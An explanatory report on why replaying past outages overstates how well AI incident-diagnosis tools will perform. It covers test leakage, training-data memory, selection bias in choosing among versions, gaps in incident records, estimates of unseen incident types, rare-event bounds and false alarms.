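Engineers improve an agent mostly by reading its mistakes and rewriting its instructions. Suppose the hosting company's engineers notice that the tool missed the payment outage, and add the line "after a release, check whether message sizes have grown". They rerun the 200 outages and the score goes up. Some of the improvement may be real, but the instructions now contain part of an answer from the test. This is the first type of leakage in Kapoor and Narayanan's taxonomy, except that the answer has leaked into a prompt instead of a trained model.

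Seegers and colleagues avoided this at Volvo by writing and tuning everything on a separate, smaller set of incidents, including the prompts, the rules of thumb and the background files that identify harmless warnings for the agents. The background files are easy to overlook, but a list of harmless warnings compiled after reading all the old incidents shows the tool what to ignore in each of them.

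Keeping the tuning and test sets apart stops working if the engineers look at the test results, change the prompt and test again, because the test set then becomes another tuning set.

### What the language model already knows

A language model learns from text up to a certain date, its training cutoff. Google published its explanation of the Gmail delay of April 2022, so a model trained in 2025 may well have learned from it. Even a perfect snapshot of the incident can't prevent this leak, because the model may already have learned the answer in training.

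People who test trading strategies on past data call this look-ahead bias. A model with a training cutoff at the end of 2025 that picks shares using news from March 2025 may remember which companies did well that summer. Knowing that a company later collapsed is enough to make it read an early report of trouble more gloomily than an investor would have at the time, even if it recalls no prices. The usual test is to run the same strategy on dates before and after the cutoff and see whether profits are smaller after it.

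An organization can do the same with incidents. Suppose 120 of the hosting company's 200 outages happened before the model's cutoff and 80 after it. The tool names the right cause in 96 of the earlier outages (80%) and 54 of the later ones (67.5%), a gap of 12.5 points. With so few outages, the 95% margin of error is also about 12.5 points, so the true gap could be from about zero to about 25 points.

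The later outages may also be harder. The engineers can check by running the same cases on an older model whose cutoff falls before all 200 outages. If its score drops from 70% on the earlier outages to 62.5% on the later ones, memory can't be the cause, which leaves only about 5 points of the newer model's 12.5-point drop that memory could explain. This correction assumes that harder outages affect both models equally, and it widens the margin of error further.

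Cutoff dates are approximate. A developer may add newer text in later rounds of training, and an incident report may come out months after the incident. If the agent can search the web during the replay, the cutoff offers no protection.

Engineers can quickly check whether a model already knows about an outage by giving it the date and the names of the affected services, without any logs, and asking for the cause. A specific and correct answer strongly suggests that the model has read about the outage. A vague one, such as "a configuration change", may only be a good guess, so it helps to ask the same question about invented outages and see how often the model gives the same explanation. A model that fails this test may still recognize the incident when it sees the error messages. Replacing names and dates with false ones makes recognition less likely, but an unusual error message can still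 identify a famous outage, and the changes may remove clues that the tool needs. Telling the model to ignore what it learned later is a weaker safeguard, because nobody can check whether it has done so.

Memory is probably a small problem for most of the hosting company's own outages, because few outsiders wrote about them. The exceptions would be outages that the company explained on a public status page and outages caused by a well-known bug in widely used software.

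### Checking the records

The remaining leaks are in the organization's own files. For code, the Volvo snapshots from just before each fix are a good model, because they kept a limited stretch of earlier change history and no later changes. The replay needs the earlier history because engineers often look through recent changes for the one that caused a fault. However, a snapshot from just before the fix can date from days after the first alarm. If engineers added logging around a suspect function while investigating, the snapshot includes that code, which points to the fault. A copy from the time of the alarm would avoid this.

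Documents also need a cut-off date, but the date on a page can be misleading. A wiki page from 2024 may contain a paragraph added after an outage in 2026, so the replay needs the version that existed at the time of the outage. If the wiki keeps no old versions, the engineers have to leave out every page that changed after the outage, including material the tool should have had.

Ramadan and colleagues recommend going by the time the system stored each item, because other timestamps often show when something happened, not when anyone could have known it. For example, hospitals mark some diagnoses as "present on admission", but staff add that mark only after they have assigned the codes. Similarly, if one of the hosting company's servers lost its connection at 2:50 and sent its logs at 3:20, the entries will be stamped 2:50, but a tool running at 3:00 would not have had them. Storage times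 don't help with a field that keeps only its latest value, since the original value is gone.

If engineers aren't sure whether a field leaks the answer, they can remove it and run the replay again. If the score falls from 75% to 62% without the "affected service" field, the tool was relying on it, and they should find out when staff filled it in. The drop alone doesn't prove a leak, because a field filled in at the start of the incident is legitimate input. Small leaks are hard to detect this way because scores can vary by a few points between identical runs.

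Removing one field at a time also fails when two fields carry the same information. If both the service and the assigned team point to payments, the tool can lose either one and still do as well. The engineers should therefore remove related fields together, and also test the tool on the suspect fields alone. Ramadan and colleagues ran the second kind of test, giving their models only the codes. If the hosting company's tool can name the cause of half the outages from the tickets alone, the tickets probably contain the answers.

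Some leaks come from the way an organization defines the answer. *Label leakage unmasked*, an audit of autism screening models, looks at public data sets in which a rule turns people's questionnaire answers into the label the models must predict. A model that sees the questionnaire can predict the label just by relearning the rule, so the audit tests the questionnaire separately from details such as age. The hosting company would have the same problem if it labeled an outage "major" whenever it lasted over an hour, and tested whether a tool could spot major outages from records that include their length.

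All these checks depend on somebody suspecting the right file or field. A silent trial avoids this because the tool responds before anyone has written the answer. Kapoor and Narayanan note that a small live deployment is one of the most common recommendations for finding leakage in commercial systems. If the tool later does better on the same outages replayed from the archive, the engineers can look for the leak by comparing the archive with a saved copy of what the tool saw during the trial.

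## What happens when a tool is chosen because it did best on past cases?

Even a replay with no leaks can give too high a score if the organization used it to choose the tool. Suppose the hosting company's engineers write 20 versions of the tool's instructions, each of which names the right cause 60% of the time, and score them all on the same 100 outages. The standard error of a score, meaning the typical distance between the score and the true rate, is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points, so some versions will score about 55% and others about 65% by luck alone. The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard errors above the middle, which puts the top-scoring version at about 69%. If the engineers adopt that version, it will still name the right cause only about 60% of the time the next year.

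Statisticians call this selection bias, or the winner's curse. The table gives the average score of the top-scoring version when every version is truly right 60% of the time and chance affects each version's score independently.

| Versions tried | 50 outages | 100 outages | 400 outages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68% | 66% | 63% |
| 20 | 73% | 69% | 65% |
| 100 | 77% | 72% | 66% |

The inflation grows fastest over the first few versions tested. With 100 outages, testing five versions inflates the best one's score by nearly 6 points, while going from 20 versions to 100 adds only about 3 more. Collecting more outages reduces the inflation slowly, since halving it takes four times as many.

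Usually some versions really are better than others. If the true rates of the 20 versions vary around 60% with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top scorer on 100 outages will get about 71% on average, but its true rate will average about 63%. The engineers are right to adopt it, since it probably beats a version picked at random, but they would be wrong to expect 71% on future outages.

### Versions scored on the same outages

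The 69% figure is right only if each version's luck is independent, but all 20 versions face the same outages. Suppose 40 of the 100 are so easy that every version solves them, 20 are so hard that none does, and each version has a 50% chance of solving each of the other 40. Each version still averages 60%, but their results can differ on only 40 outages, so the best version will score about 66%. But if the 100 outages happen to be easier than usual, all 20 scores will be too high, and comparing the versions can't reveal this.

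Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied a language model that rewrites its own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of cases. Hu and Tang found that the four versions shared roughly half of the random error in their measured gains. This would make the inflation in the best version's measured gain about 30% smaller than if the errors were independent.

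The remaining overstatement was still large, partly because the program reused the same cases in every round. With 16 cases, the final version's score was 13 to 20 points above its accuracy on 600 cases not used to choose it. With 256 cases, the excess was 1 to 5 points. GEPA, a widely known program for improving prompts, had the same problem. When it started from a prompt that was already good and had 16 cases to choose with, its scores showed improvements of 25 points on each of two tasks, but the real improvements were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

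The top scores in public rankings of AI models are less inflated because the rankings use more cases. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the inflation by repeatedly resampling the tasks and ranking the models again. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks with scores for 173 systems, the estimate was 0.9 points for the two tied leaders. On two sets of only 50 tasks, it was 3.1 and 3.9 points. Even 0.9 points matters when competitors are close: the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

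The hosting company's case is probably more typical for a buyer. If the company compares a dozen equally good tools on its 200 outages and the best scores 75%, that score is about 5 points too high when the tools' luck is independent, and about 3.5 points too high when half of the luck is common to all of them.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

People who design trading strategies have worried about this for longer, because a computer can test millions of rules on old prices with little effort. In *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) show how easily a worthless rule can look good. They generated 1,000 days of random prices, which contain no pattern to exploit, and searched 8,800 trading rules. Each rule entered the market on a fixed day of the month, bet on a rise or a fall, held the position for a set number of days, and got out early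 if losses reached a limit.

The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. The Sharpe ratio is a rule's average return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much the returns vary. A standard test gave less than a 1% chance that the rule was worthless, because the test assumes that the researcher tried only one rule.

To address this, they estimate how often choosing the best past performer fails. The probability of backtest overfitting is the probability that the version that scores best on one part of the history ranks below the median version on the rest.

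1. Make a table with a column for each version tried and a row for each day or other period.
2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks, in date order. They suggest 16 for most cases.
3. List every way of choosing half of the blocks. With 16 blocks there are 12,870.
4. For each choice, find the version that did best on the chosen blocks, and look up its rank among all the versions on the other blocks.
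5. Work out the share of choices in which that rank is below the median.

For the random prices, the probability of overfitting was 55%. The researchers then added a real monthly pattern to another set of random prices and repeated the search. The best rule's Sharpe ratio was 1.54, not much higher than before, but the probability of overfitting was only 13%.

The hosting company could divide its 200 outages into ten blocks of 20, which can be split into two halves in 252 ways. If its 20 versions are equally good, the winner on one half will rank in the bottom half of the versions on the other about 50% of the time. The engineers can also measure the inflation in the winner's score by averaging how far it drops between the two halves. In the example with independent luck, it would drop about 9 points.

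The probability is high if all 20 versions are equally good, even though the choice then does no harm, as Bailey and colleagues acknowledge. The method can't detect a leak, because a leak would raise the scores in every block. The result also looks better than it should if the list of versions leaves out failures or includes versions that nobody would seriously have used. And because both halves come from the same file of old outages, a low probability doesn't show that the chosen version will do well on new kinds of outage.

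### What happened to trading strategies after the backtest

Quantopian ran a website where people could write trading algorithms and test them on old prices. *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared how 888 of these algorithms did in those tests with how they did on at least six months of market data from after each was finished. The people who wrote them couldn't have tuned them to the later data.

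The backtest Sharpe ratio was almost useless as a forecast, explaining less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance (a correlation below about 0.16). The researchers also found that the more backtests an author had run on an algorithm, the further its later performance fell short of its backtest.

Noise partly explains the first result. Over six months, chance alone typically moves an annual Sharpe ratio by about 1.4 in either direction, so even a perfect measure of skill would have predicted the later figures poorly. The second result is better evidence of selection bias, because noise in the later period would not by itself produce a larger shortfall for people who had tested more. Other features of the backtest were more informative, and a model that combined many of them explained 17% of the variation in later performance among algorithms it had not seen.

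Trading agents built on language models have repeated this history quickly. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, describes agents that beat their strongest rivals by 15 to 30% in annualized return, each over one short period with arbitrarily chosen dates. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, retested two such agents, FinMem and FinAgent. FinMem's developers had reported a gain of 62% on Tesla shares over six months. In the retest of the same six months, it gained 20% with one OpenAI model and 5% with another. (The original study left out details such as trading costs, so the settings may explain some of that difference.)

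The team then extended the test to 2004–2024 and to more than 100 stocks, including companies that had since left the market. On stocks picked at random, buying and holding returned 6.7% a year, while FinAgent returned 4.5% and FinMem lost 0.1%. The language models' training data probably covered most of those two decades, which should have helped them. On stocks chosen for their recent gains, FinAgent earned more than buying and holding, 14.0% a year against 9.9%, but with a much lower Sharpe ratio.

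Some of the apparent differences between trading agents come from random variation between runs. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested six models on three periods of the US stock market, in 91 runs. No run had a significant return beyond what its exposure to the market and to common investing styles would explain. Two runs of the same model that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the program's random choices, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models in the 2026 period were 8.7 points apart. Anyone who ran each model once and picked the winner would have been choosing largely by luck.

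### Does finance overstate the problem?

Choosing by past results is probably less reliable for trading strategies than for most incident tools, partly because market returns are extremely noisy. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1, which most investors would be happy with, needs about four years of returns before its average excess return is two standard errors above zero. It takes only about 50 outages to distinguish a tool that is right 60% of the time from one that is right 40% of the time.

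The other reason a trading rule can fail is competition. When enough traders learn that a pattern is profitable, their trading removes the profit. By contrast, an expired security certificate doesn't become harder to diagnose because a tool has diagnosed one before. Many outages recur for similarly ordinary reasons, such as full disks and mistyped settings, and what a tool has learned about recognizing them will probably still apply next year.

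Security and fraud are more like the market, because a criminal who can get the same email filter as the hosting company can rewrite a message until it passes. The version that did best on last year's attacks may then be the one attackers have studied most, and correcting for luck will not account for that.

Incident tools are also tested on far fewer cases than trading strategies are. Bailey and colleagues used 1,000 days of prices in their example, and few organizations have 1,000 well-documented outages. Until recently, people wrote each version of a tool by hand, so there were few versions to compare. Programs such as GEPA can now write and score dozens of prompts in one run, so the number of tries is moving towards what is common in trading.

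### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to set some cases aside for a final test. The hosting company could set aside its 60 most recent outages, choose among the 20 versions on the other 140, and run only the winner on the 60. Any luck that helped the winner was on the other 140 outages, so its final score has no selection bias. But with only 60 outages and a true rate of 60%, that score has a 95% margin of error of about 12 points either way. The engineers also choose less reliably with 140 outages than with 200, and they can't tune on the most recent outages, which are the most like next year's.

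Bailey and colleagues dislike this method for these reasons, and they cite advice against using it with fewer than 1,000 observations. That minimum would rule it out for almost every organization's incidents, and it seems too strict for a tool whose successes are easy to count. Hu and Tang tried the method by scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 unused cases. This removed the bias on average and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. With a set of that size, an organization could detect that a gain is mostly imaginary, but it could not confirm a real gain of 3 points. It could use the set only once, because retuning after the result would turn it into another tuning set.

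Splitting the same cases many times makes fuller use of them. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, first freeze the shortlist of candidates. They then repeatedly divide a set of cases not used in tuning, use one part to decide which candidates to favor and the other to score that decision, and average the results. Every case serves both purposes, though never in the same split. The average estimates how well the whole procedure of tuning and choosing performs, and is less informative about any one version.

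Walk-forward testing does something similar in date order. Suppose the 200 outages are spread evenly over eight quarters. The engineers choose the best version on the first four quarters and test it on the fifth. Then they choose again using the first five and test on the sixth, and so on to the eighth. This gives 100 test outages instead of 60, and each one happened after the outages used to choose the version, as in real use. Li and colleagues used rolling windows of this general kind for their trading agents. However, the first year's outages are never used as tests, and the early choices rest on few cases. A different version may also win each of the four rounds, and then the combined score doesn't measure any single version. If a vendor tuned the tool on all eight quarters beforehand, the test outages have already influenced the tool, and testing in date order doesn't correct for that.

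Keeping a log of every version tried uses up no cases. Engineers and buyers need the log to look up roughly how much luck to expect in the best result, or to compute the probability of backtest overfitting. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) points out that fairly few tries are enough to produce an impressive backtest, and that analysts rarely report how many they made.

AI developers have been no more open. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks models by users' votes, and found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions there before releasing its Llama 4 models. In an experiment, two identical copies of one model scored 1069 and 1052, so a developer could gain 17 points by entering the same model twice and publishing the better score. The researchers want the site to publish every score permanently. The hosting company can't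 require a vendor to do that, but it can ask how many versions the vendor scored on the cases behind its advertised figure, and discount the figure if the vendor doesn't know.

The log has to include even small changes, such as a reworded sentence or a different cut-off for alarms. Bailey and colleagues allow an exception only when a program searches step by step for a better version, in which case they would count only the final version.

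Stricter rules for accepting a new version helped little in Hu and Tang's experiments. One rule chose the best version on half of the cases and adopted it only if it also won on the other half. With 16 cases, this rule did 1.6 points worse than simply keeping the top scorer, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The evidence so far suggests that engineers can keep adopting the version that scores best, as long as they use something other than that score to forecast how it will perform.

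Writing the forecast down in advance, as OpenAI did before it looked at the real rates for GPT-5.4, stops people from reinterpreting the result afterward or reporting only the findings that came out well. In Hu and Tang's early runs, rewriting seemed to make a model worse at sorting bank customers' questions. When they wrote this down as a prediction and tested it with fresh runs, the loss shrank to 0.6 points, which could easily be chance.

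This remedy requires the hosting company to wait for new outages. The company might predict in writing that the chosen version will name the right cause in 63% of them, whatever its score in the replay. At 25 outages a quarter, the margin of error would be about 19 points either way after three months and still nearly 10 after a year.

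## How representative are recorded incidents of those to come?

Setting some outages aside for a final test keeps the luck that helped a version win from inflating its final score, but those outages come from the same records as the rest. If the records don't resemble next year's outages, every score based on them will be off in the same way, however carefully the engineers choose a version and test it.

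An outage enters the hosting company's file only if a monitor or a person detects it, somebody reports it, the company considers it serious enough to count, and the engineers settle on a cause. Each step leaves out some outages, and those left out are rarely a random sample.

### Incidents that nobody records

The best evidence on the first three steps comes from hospitals, because outsiders have compared patients' medical records with the hospitals' own lists of incidents. HHS OIG, the inspector general's office of the US health department, did this in *Adverse Events in Hospitals* for a sample of 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018. All were on Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for people over 65. Reviewers read the patients' records and found that about a quarter of Medicare patients had suffered harm that month.

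The office then asked the hospitals whether those events were in their own systems. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 94 of the 266 harm events (35%) were in the hospitals' systems, 49% were not, and the office couldn't tell for the other 16%. HHS OIG published its findings in 2025 as *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*.

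Of the harm events that hospitals didn't record, staff hadn't considered 46% to be harm, and another 18% were of a kind that it wasn't the hospital's practice to record. Hospitals were no more likely to record severe harm than temporary harm, and they missed harm from surgery and other procedures more often than other harm. Tests that replay the recorded events would therefore include too few surgical cases.

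Replaying an incident also requires knowing its cause, and hospitals often did not look for it. The office had enough information to tell whether hospitals had investigated 48 of the 94 recorded events, and they had investigated only 17 of those 48. If those 48 are typical, hospitals both recorded and investigated roughly one harm event in eight.

National collections are even narrower. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals should have reported 15 of the 94 events to outside authorities but reported only five. A vendor that builds a tool on such a collection is working with a fraction of the incidents hospitals recorded, which are themselves only some of those that occurred.

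Older figures are even lower. In 2012, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* reported that incident reporting systems captured 14% of patient harm events. The later study also counted events that hospitals had picked up by other means, such as monitoring patients or reviewing records, so the two figures don't show that hospitals improved. A 2016 review by Hibbert and colleagues, cited in *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool*, concluded that voluntary reports capture about 4% of the events found by a structured search of medical records.

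The hosting company can make a similar comparison, because different methods of detection miss different events. Suppose a year of customer complaints describes 50 real outages, and the company can match only 30 of them to its file. The file is then missing about 40% of the outages that customers complain about, and the engineers can check whether the 20 missing outages have something in common.

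### How filtering to solved cases changes the score

The fourth step, settling on a cause, tends to remove the hardest incidents. Engineers solve an outage when it leaves clear evidence, and a tool needs much the same evidence. Suppose the hosting company had 260 outages, solved 200 and never explained the other 60. The tool's 75% success rate covers only the 200 solved outages. If it would have found the right cause in 30% of the unexplained ones, its rate over all 260 would be about 65%. Nobody can check the 30%, because the true causes of those outages are unknown. The engineers can only work out that the overall rate lies between 58%, if the tool would have failed on all 60, and 81%, if it would have solved them all.

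Researchers, too, select incidents by how well they are documented. Tran and colleagues considered nine providers for their collection of public incident reports and dropped three because most of those providers' reports gave too little detail about causes and repairs. They also dropped many raw reports from the remaining providers that contained little more than a notice that the problem was over.

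Easy cases can also go missing. One reason hospitals gave for not investigating a harm event was that they had known the cause immediately and dealt with it. Similarly, an engineer who empties a full disk in two minutes may never write a report. A file can therefore underrepresent both the hardest and the simplest outages, and whether the score comes out too high or too low depends on the company's rules for writing reports. It would help if the engineers counted the outages they left out of the 200 and recorded why.

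### A varied set cannot estimate a rate

Some test sets are unrepresentative on purpose. Seegers and colleagues chose their 12 Volvo incidents to differ as much as possible in six respects, including the visible symptom, the part of the software at fault, the size of the repair and the quality of the hints in the ticket. This is a sensible way to find out which kinds of incident a tool can't handle, since 12 incidents chosen at random might have included several versions of the same fault.

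But the share of such a set that a tool solves doesn't predict the share of future incidents it will solve, because the set gives every type of incident the same weight and some types will occur more often than others. Seegers and colleagues acknowledge that their 12 cannot represent the whole population of incidents. Suppose the hosting company picks one outage of each of 12 types and the tool solves nine, or 75%. If the three types it fails on are expired certificates, full disks and bad releases, and these account for half of next year's outages, the tool will solve about half of that year's outages. If the three are rare types that occur once in several years, it will solve nearly all of them.

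### How often do incidents repeat?

How much this matters depends on how many of next year's outages will be of a type already recorded. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents*, studied a year of incidents in a Microsoft email service that delivers about 150 billion messages a day. Experienced engineers categorized each of the 653 incidents by cause, and 163 (25%) belonged to a new category.

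Of the incidents that recurred, 93.8% did so within 20 days. An invalid setting entered by a customer caused 11 incidents in 15 days, and a network problem caused 22 in a week. Chen and colleagues suggest that engineers sometimes fix the symptom but not the cause, or depend on an outside service that keeps failing. Much of the repetition therefore comes in bursts, each from a single unrepaired fault.

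Incidents don't seem to get much easier to handle when they recur. Saha and Hoi (2022), in *Mining Root Cause Knowledge from Cloud Service Incident Investigations for AIOps*, examined more than 2,000 incident investigations at the software company Salesforce. Repeated incidents occurred quarter after quarter, and they were about as severe and took engineers about as long to resolve as other incidents. Saha and Hoi attribute this largely to the lack of a good way to reuse past investigations, which a tool for looking up old cases could provide.

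A larger study found fewer close repeats. In *Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4* (2024), Microsoft researchers Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues used 101,308 incidents from more than a thousand services. They matched each new incident with the most similar earlier one and scored the similarity from 0 to 1. The score was above 0.8, which they call highly relevant, in 18.8% of cases, and below 0.2, which they call entirely unique, in 10.7%. About 70% fell in between.

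These figures don't contradict the 75% of repeats in the email service, because Chen and colleagues relied on engineers' judgments of whether two incidents had the same kind of cause, while Zhang and colleagues compared incident descriptions. Incidents with the same cause can have very different descriptions, and incidents with nearly identical descriptions, such as two tickets titled "checkout slow", can have different causes.

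How often incidents recur also varies between organizations. Seegers and colleagues consider Volvo's truck failures too varied and rare to solve by looking up past tickets.

### What repetition means for tools that look up past cases

Chen and colleagues built RCACopilot, a tool that relies on incidents recurring. When an alert fires, it runs a workflow that engineers wrote for that type of alert, which collects logs and measurements. A language model, GPT-4 in the main test, summarizes these in about 120 words. The tool then finds five similar past incidents from different categories, and the model either picks the one most likely to have the same cause or labels the incident as new.

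Chen and colleagues' tool gives recent incidents much more weight, multiplying each past incident's similarity score by e^(−0.3t), where t is the time between it and the new incident. They don't specify the unit of t, but if it is days, a week-old incident keeps about 12% of its score and a 20-day-old one about 0.2%. This suits an email service where faults return within days, but a fault that comes back once a year would be hard for the tool to match.

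RCACopilot named the right category for about 77% of test incidents (a micro-F1 of 0.766, which counts every incident equally). The score fell to 0.533 when every category counted equally, whether it had 27 incidents or one. The gap suggests the tool does much better on common causes than on rare ones. Without any past incidents, GPT-4 scored 0.026. That version may have had little information about which labels the engineers used, so the score probably understates its ability to interpret the incidents.

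The 77% may overstate how well the tool would do on live incidents. Chen and colleagues used 75% of the incidents as past cases and tested on the remaining 25%, but they don't say whether they split them by date. If the split was random, later repeats of a test incident could end up among the past cases. The formula wouldn't exclude them, because it uses the length of the time gap but not which incident came first.

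As a rough check, if the 163 incidents are the first in each category, only 490 of the 653 incidents (75%) had an earlier case to match. A tool that could only succeed by matching would then have been right at most 75% of the time over the year. The score of 77% therefore suggests that the test contained a smaller share of new causes than the full year. A random split would explain this, but so would a split by date, because the engineers had seen most of the common faults by the last few months.

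Zhang and colleagues split their incidents by date and used the last 1,000 as the test. They gave GPT-4 the title and summary of each incident along with 20 past ones. Its answers scored about 41% higher with the 20 most similar incidents than with 20 random ones, based on how closely the text matched the recorded cause. Random examples were only about 6% better than none, so nearly all of the benefit came from the examples being relevant. The researchers acknowledge that the method struggles with completely new incidents.

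They also asked the people responsible for 28 incidents to rate the suggested causes from 1 to 5, and the average was 2.47. The tool had no logs to examine and its model is now old, so a current agent would very likely do better. It would still do better on repeats than on new incidents. Tran and colleagues found that giving newer models five similar past incidents from public reports also helped, consistently but modestly.

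The hosting company should therefore score repeats and new types separately, counting an outage as a repeat only if an earlier one was of the same type. Suppose its tool is right in 90% of repeats and 30% of new types. If three-quarters of the outages in the replay are repeats, the overall score is 75%. If only half of next year's outages are repeats, the same tool will be right 60% of the time.

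### The chance that the next incident is new

The hosting company can use the Good–Turing estimate to forecast how often the tool will face a new type of outage. The estimate is the number of outage types recorded exactly once, divided by the total number of recorded outages. According to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, it comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good's wartime work on the German navy's Enigma cipher. Barakat's *Towards the absence of bugs* gives the formula, which Good published in 1953 for estimating the chance that the next animal or plant in a sample belongs to an unseen species.

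Suppose the hosting company's 200 outages include 30 types that occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next outage is of a type not in the file is 30/200, or 15%.

This method works because it treats each recorded outage as if it were the next one. When one outage is removed from the file, its type is missing from the other 199 only if no other outage was of that type. Repeating this for all 200 outages gives 30 whose type would have been new.

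The estimate is fairly rough. If another 15 types occurred exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 8% to 22%.

*STADS* (2018) applies the same method to fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it large numbers of generated inputs. If a long run has exposed no error, any error would be something not yet seen, so the estimated chance that the next input reveals something new is an upper bound on the chance that it exposes an error. For the hosting company, 15% is similarly an upper limit on how often incidents of unseen types will defeat the tool, since the tool will solve some of them.

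The 15% is the estimated chance that the hosting company's next outage will be of a new type, whereas Microsoft's 163 of 653 is the share of a whole year's incidents that were new when they happened. The first incident that year was bound to be new, and later ones were less and less likely to be. If the hosting company's 200 outages cover 60 types, then 60 of them, or 30%, were new when they happened. The chance that the next one is new is only half as high, because the records now cover most of the common types. Chen and colleagues don't report how many categories occurred exactly once, so nobody can calculate the equivalent estimate for the email service. It can't be above 25%, because at most 163 categories occurred once.

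All this assumes that each outage is an independent draw from an unchanging mix of types. Bursts of outages from the same cause violate this assumption. If one unrepaired fault causes 11 outages in 15 days, a type that has really occurred once is counted 11 times, and the estimated chance that the next outage is of a new type comes out too low. The engineers can correct for this by merging outages with the same cause that occur within, for example, 20 days of each other. Suppose this turns the 200 outages into 120 separate episodes, and 42 types have only one episode. The estimated chance that the next episode is of a new type is then 42/120, or 35%.

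Changes to the company's systems also break the assumption that the mix of incidents stays the same, because a new database brings faults that the old mix didn't contain. Anything that learns from earlier attempts breaks it too. In a 2021 paper for ESEC/FSE, a software engineering conference, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz examine fuzzing programs that use earlier inputs to choose later ones, so the chance of finding a given error rises during the run. An estimate that treats this chance as constant can then be too low. Attackers also learn, since a criminal who finds a trick that works will use it more often.

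The answer also depends on how finely engineers divide incidents into types. RCACopilot labeled a disk-full incident, a type new to the system, an "I/O bottleneck" (I/O means reading and writing data), while the engineers who investigated it chose "disk full". A company with four broad categories would almost never see a new type, but it would rarely see an old one if every faulty line of code had its own category. The useful level of detail is the one at which outages of the same type need the same kind of diagnosis.

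### What a clean record shows about rare events

Severe outages are usually rare, so a replay contains few of them, and a tool may handle them all without a mistake and still be unreliable. By the rule of three, if a tool makes no serious mistakes in n cases, its true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. With 60 cases, that is 5%.

The rule comes from calculating how likely a record with no serious mistakes would be. A tool that makes a serious mistake in 5% of cases has a 95% chance of getting through one case safely, and a chance of 0.95^60, or about 4.6%, of getting through 60 in a row. A tool with a higher rate would be even less likely to produce such a record.

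Drug safety specialists use the rule when a side effect doesn't appear in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulators also prefer it to voluntary reports for estimating how common a side effect is, for much the same reason that the hosting company can't count its outages from its reports alone. The rule gives an upper limit that may be far above the true rate, and the article warns that it can make some unobserved side effects look more common than they are.

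For the worst outages, the upper limit on the tool's failure rate is too high to rule out much. If only four of the hosting company's 200 outages involved lost data and the tool handled all four well, its failure rate on such outages could still be as high as 53%. (This figure comes from an exact calculation because the rule of three is too crude for so few cases.) To show that the rate is below 1%, the company would need about 300 such outages with no failures, which would take about 75 years at four a year.

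Incidents that come in bursts weaken the evidence further. If the 60 outages came from 20 separate faults, handling them all well counts as closer to 20 successes than 60, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 5% to about 15%.

### False alarms in quiet periods

An incident replay includes only incidents, so its score doesn't measure how the tool behaves the rest of the time. This limitation matters most for tools that raise alarms.

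Suppose the hosting company tests a tool that checks its systems every hour and warns of outages. Of the 8,760 hours in a year, 100 contained an outage. The tool raises an alarm in 80 of those 100, so it scores 80% in a replay of the incidents. If it also raises an alarm in 2% of the 8,660 hours without an outage, it produces about 173 false alarms. Only 80 of its 253 alarms, or about 32%, are then correct.

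| Quiet hours with an alarm | False alarms in a year | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 90% |
| 0.5% | 43 | 65% |
| 2% | 173 | 32% |
| 5% | 433 | 16% |

All four tools would catch 80% of the 100 outages in a replay, but engineers would soon ignore the one in the bottom row. The problem is worse when incidents are rarer. If there were only ten outages in the year and the tool caught eight, a 2% false-alarm rate would mean that only about 4% of its alarms were right.

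Replaying quiet hours as well would fix this. Running all 8,660 may cost too much with a language model, but a random sample gives a rough answer. If the tool raises 10 alarms in 500 quiet hours, its estimated false alarm rate is 2%, with a 95% range of about 1% to 3.7%. Between 20% and 48% of its alarms would then be right. The sample has to be random because engineers who pick uneventful hours leave out the busy sales days and large releases that are most likely to trigger a false alarm.

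If the company's file misses outages as hospitals' systems miss harm, an alarm in a "quiet" hour may have signaled an outage that nobody recorded. The engineers should investigate a sample of these alarms before counting them all as false. If 20 of the 173 turned out to match real outages, the share of correct alarms would rise from 32% to about 39%.

Tools that name causes need a similar test. If the hosting company runs its tool whenever an alert fires, some alerts will be false alarms, and the tool should report that nothing is wrong. All 200 recorded outages had a real fault, so the replay does not penalize a tool that always names one.

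## Which changes over time make past results misleading?

A file that fairly represents last year's outages can still be a poor guide to next year's, because the hosting company will buy new hardware, take on different customers and rewrite its software. Researchers call such a change between test and use a distribution shift. *Validation of risk prediction models applied to longitudinal electronic health record data* (Li, Salimi-Khorshidi and colleagues, 2022) uses a common division into three kinds, which are the first three below. A fourth kind, a change in the data feed, also affects incident records.

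- The mix of cases changes (covariate shift). Suppose the company hands most of its databases to an outside provider. A tool that is better at database faults than at network faults will score lower overall, although it is as good as ever at each kind.
- The outcome becomes more or less common (prior probability shift). The company replaces its old disks, and the share of servers that fail in a given month falls from 10% to 5%.
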